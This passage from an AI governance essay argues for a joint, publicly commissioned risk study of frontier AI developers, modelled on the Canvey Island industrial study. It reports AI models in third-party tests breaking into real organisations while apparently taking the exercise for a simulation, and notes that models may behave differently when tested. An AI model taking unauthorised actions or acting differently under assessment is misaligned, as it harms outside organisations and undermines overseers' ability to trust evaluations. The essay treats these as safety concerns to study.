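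Irregular argues that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. A risk assessment needs both counts, because the cause determines how often such events happen and the number of organisations affected determines how much harm each one does. Irregular's account does not give the total number of incidents and mainly examines the matching name, although Anthropic had described three intrusions with different circumstances.

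Other evidence suggests that the developers' risks are not completely dependent. Google says that its model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real service. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model that it had deliberately given internet access, so Irregular's mistake was not the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both cases. In a separate incident, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The middle row of the table therefore fits the incidents better than either extreme, but the incidents cannot show what share of the risk is common to the developers. They were testing failures that did limited damage, and a catastrophe might have quite different causes.

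The fix also affected all four developers. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests. This change at a single supplier removed a danger that the developers' four safety frameworks had not prevented.

### Who could refuse a newcomer?

At Canvey one inspectorate could enter every plant, and ministers could decide planning applications. AI developers have headquarters in several countries, and no authority covers all of them. Anterola and colleagues conclude that no existing legal instrument could enforce even a common minimum standard across the companies. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a shared one. Anterola and colleagues think an enforceable common standard would most likely come through the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a successor to the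 Californian law.

The Lawfare article instead proposes the model used for American stockbrokers, whose industry body, FINRA, writes binding rules that the government can approve or change. The Frontier Model Forum could grow into something similar, but for now membership is voluntary and the forum has no legal authority. A compulsory forum would resemble the partnership that holds Chemelot's permit, and might be just as reluctant to press its most powerful members.

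Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a new developer to get a permit. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model already on the European market. But the Act sets no limit on the combined risk from all models, so the Commission cannot reject an otherwise acceptable model on the ground that older ones have used up the tolerable risk.

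Restricting who can use a developer's model has a similar effect to moving a tank away from houses, because the model or tank stays the same but fewer people are in danger. Moving the developer to another town would achieve nothing, so a regulator could treat access as planners treat distance, and allow a model for vetted customers that it would not allow for the general public. This works only until the developer lets people download the model. After that, users can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers, and no authority can recall every copy.

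Downloadable models also remain in use after their developer goes out of business, so a total for the cluster would have to include developers that no longer exist. The danger from a British Gas terminal, by contrast, ends when the company closes it and empties the tanks.

### How strong is the comparison?

The strongest argument for treating AI developers as a cluster is that the public bears the sum of their risks, while each decision concerns a single company or model. Each addition can look small beside the existing risk, as the proposed refineries did at Canvey and as a new model may beside its rivals. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. Assessing all the companies together would show the total of these small additions,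 and could also include disasters that no single model would cause. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) criticises the AI safety levels that developers assign to their models for overlooking the combined effect of several models.

The comparison has serious methodological problems. AI has no long record of accidents, no sites on a map and no fixed set of machines, and much of the danger comes from people who mean harm. A Canvey-style total of "140 in a million" would suggest a precision that nobody could defend. The reason for wanting a total still holds, however. If seven companies could each cause a catastrophe, the public's risk is larger than any one company's assessment shows, unless all seven would fail together, and finding that out would require a joint study. The comparison therefore justifies such a study more readily than a joint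 numerical limit.

### What a Canvey-type study of AI would need

A public body would have to commission the study. Irregular works for several developers, and if the companies paid for the study, it would raise the problem Ziosi and colleagues describe of keeping outside assessors independent of the firms that hire them. Competition law is another reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter American developers from testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when this would be clearly beneficial. If each company reported to a government body, as the operators at Canvey did to the HSE, rivals would not have to see one another's records.

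The investigators would need access comparable to a visit to every plant. Testing the public version of a model is not enough, because the risk also depends on how well the company keeps dangerous users out. Anterola and colleagues would ask for evidence that includes how often a company's customer checks let the wrong person through, how often users get round its monitoring, how easily they take over other people's accounts and how well the company protects the model from theft. The investigators would also need governments' knowledge of attackers and records of near misses, some of which will come from new laws. According to METR, California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require them to do so within 72 hours.

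A cluster study could begin its list of scenarios with those that SB 53 and the European code both cover, which METR notes are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. The European code also covers harmful manipulation. The study would have to add events that involve several developers, such as one contractor's mistake, a method of defeating safeguards that works on every company's models, or an attacker who uses one model to plan and another to carry out the plan. It would also have to choose a period over which to count harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a study that counted only harm within twelve months of a model's release could miss the resulting harm.

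One team should make all the estimates with one method, as at Canvey, because adding up the companies' own figures would count overlapping misuse several times. The team could estimate the yearly harm with all the developers' models available and with none of them available. The difference is the total, which is $13 billion in the earlier example of three similar models. To find each company's share, the team could add the companies one at a time and average the harm each one adds over every possible order. In the example, the first company adds $9 billion, the second $3 billion and the third $1 billion, so each company's share is about $4.3 billion, and the shares add up to the total. The team should count each shared cause once, including the harm it does at every developer it affects.

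The experts who supply the probabilities may also have an interest in low results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests giving different assessors different steps of an attack, so that none can steer the final figure. This would work only if each expert judged a step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. If three steps are independent and each succeeds one time in ten, the attack succeeds one time in 1,000, but if an attacker skilled enough for one step is usually skilled enough for the rest, the true rate could be close to one in ten. The result might be a range in dollars for cyberattacks, and perhaps only a ranking of the developers' safeguards for biological weapons, where the evidence is thinner.

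Speed would matter more than it did in 1978. The Canvey study took two years, and in that time AI developers would probably replace most of the models being studied. Borrowing from the cheaper Rijnmond method, the team could work out the scenarios and the harm from each once, then update only the capabilities, safeguards and numbers of users when a company releases a new model.

A second team with the same access as the first would have to check the work, as Battelle did for the Rijnmond study. It would also have to check for a problem Battelle never faced, because an AI model, unlike an ammonia tank, might behave differently when tested. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) points out that in mature fields the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. The models in Irregular's tests attacked real organisations while they mistook the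 whole exercise for a simulation, so a model's assumptions about its surroundings can affect the results. The second team should repeat some tests in disguised settings and compare the results with records of ordinary use.

The commissioning body should publish the total as a range, along with the method, each developer's share and the second team's objections. It could withhold the details of working attacks. Irregular's account of its own incidents is an example to avoid. Woodward complained to The Record that it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and contained nothing an outsider could check. The UK AI Security Institute did better when its own tests went wrong. It named the models, reported how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.
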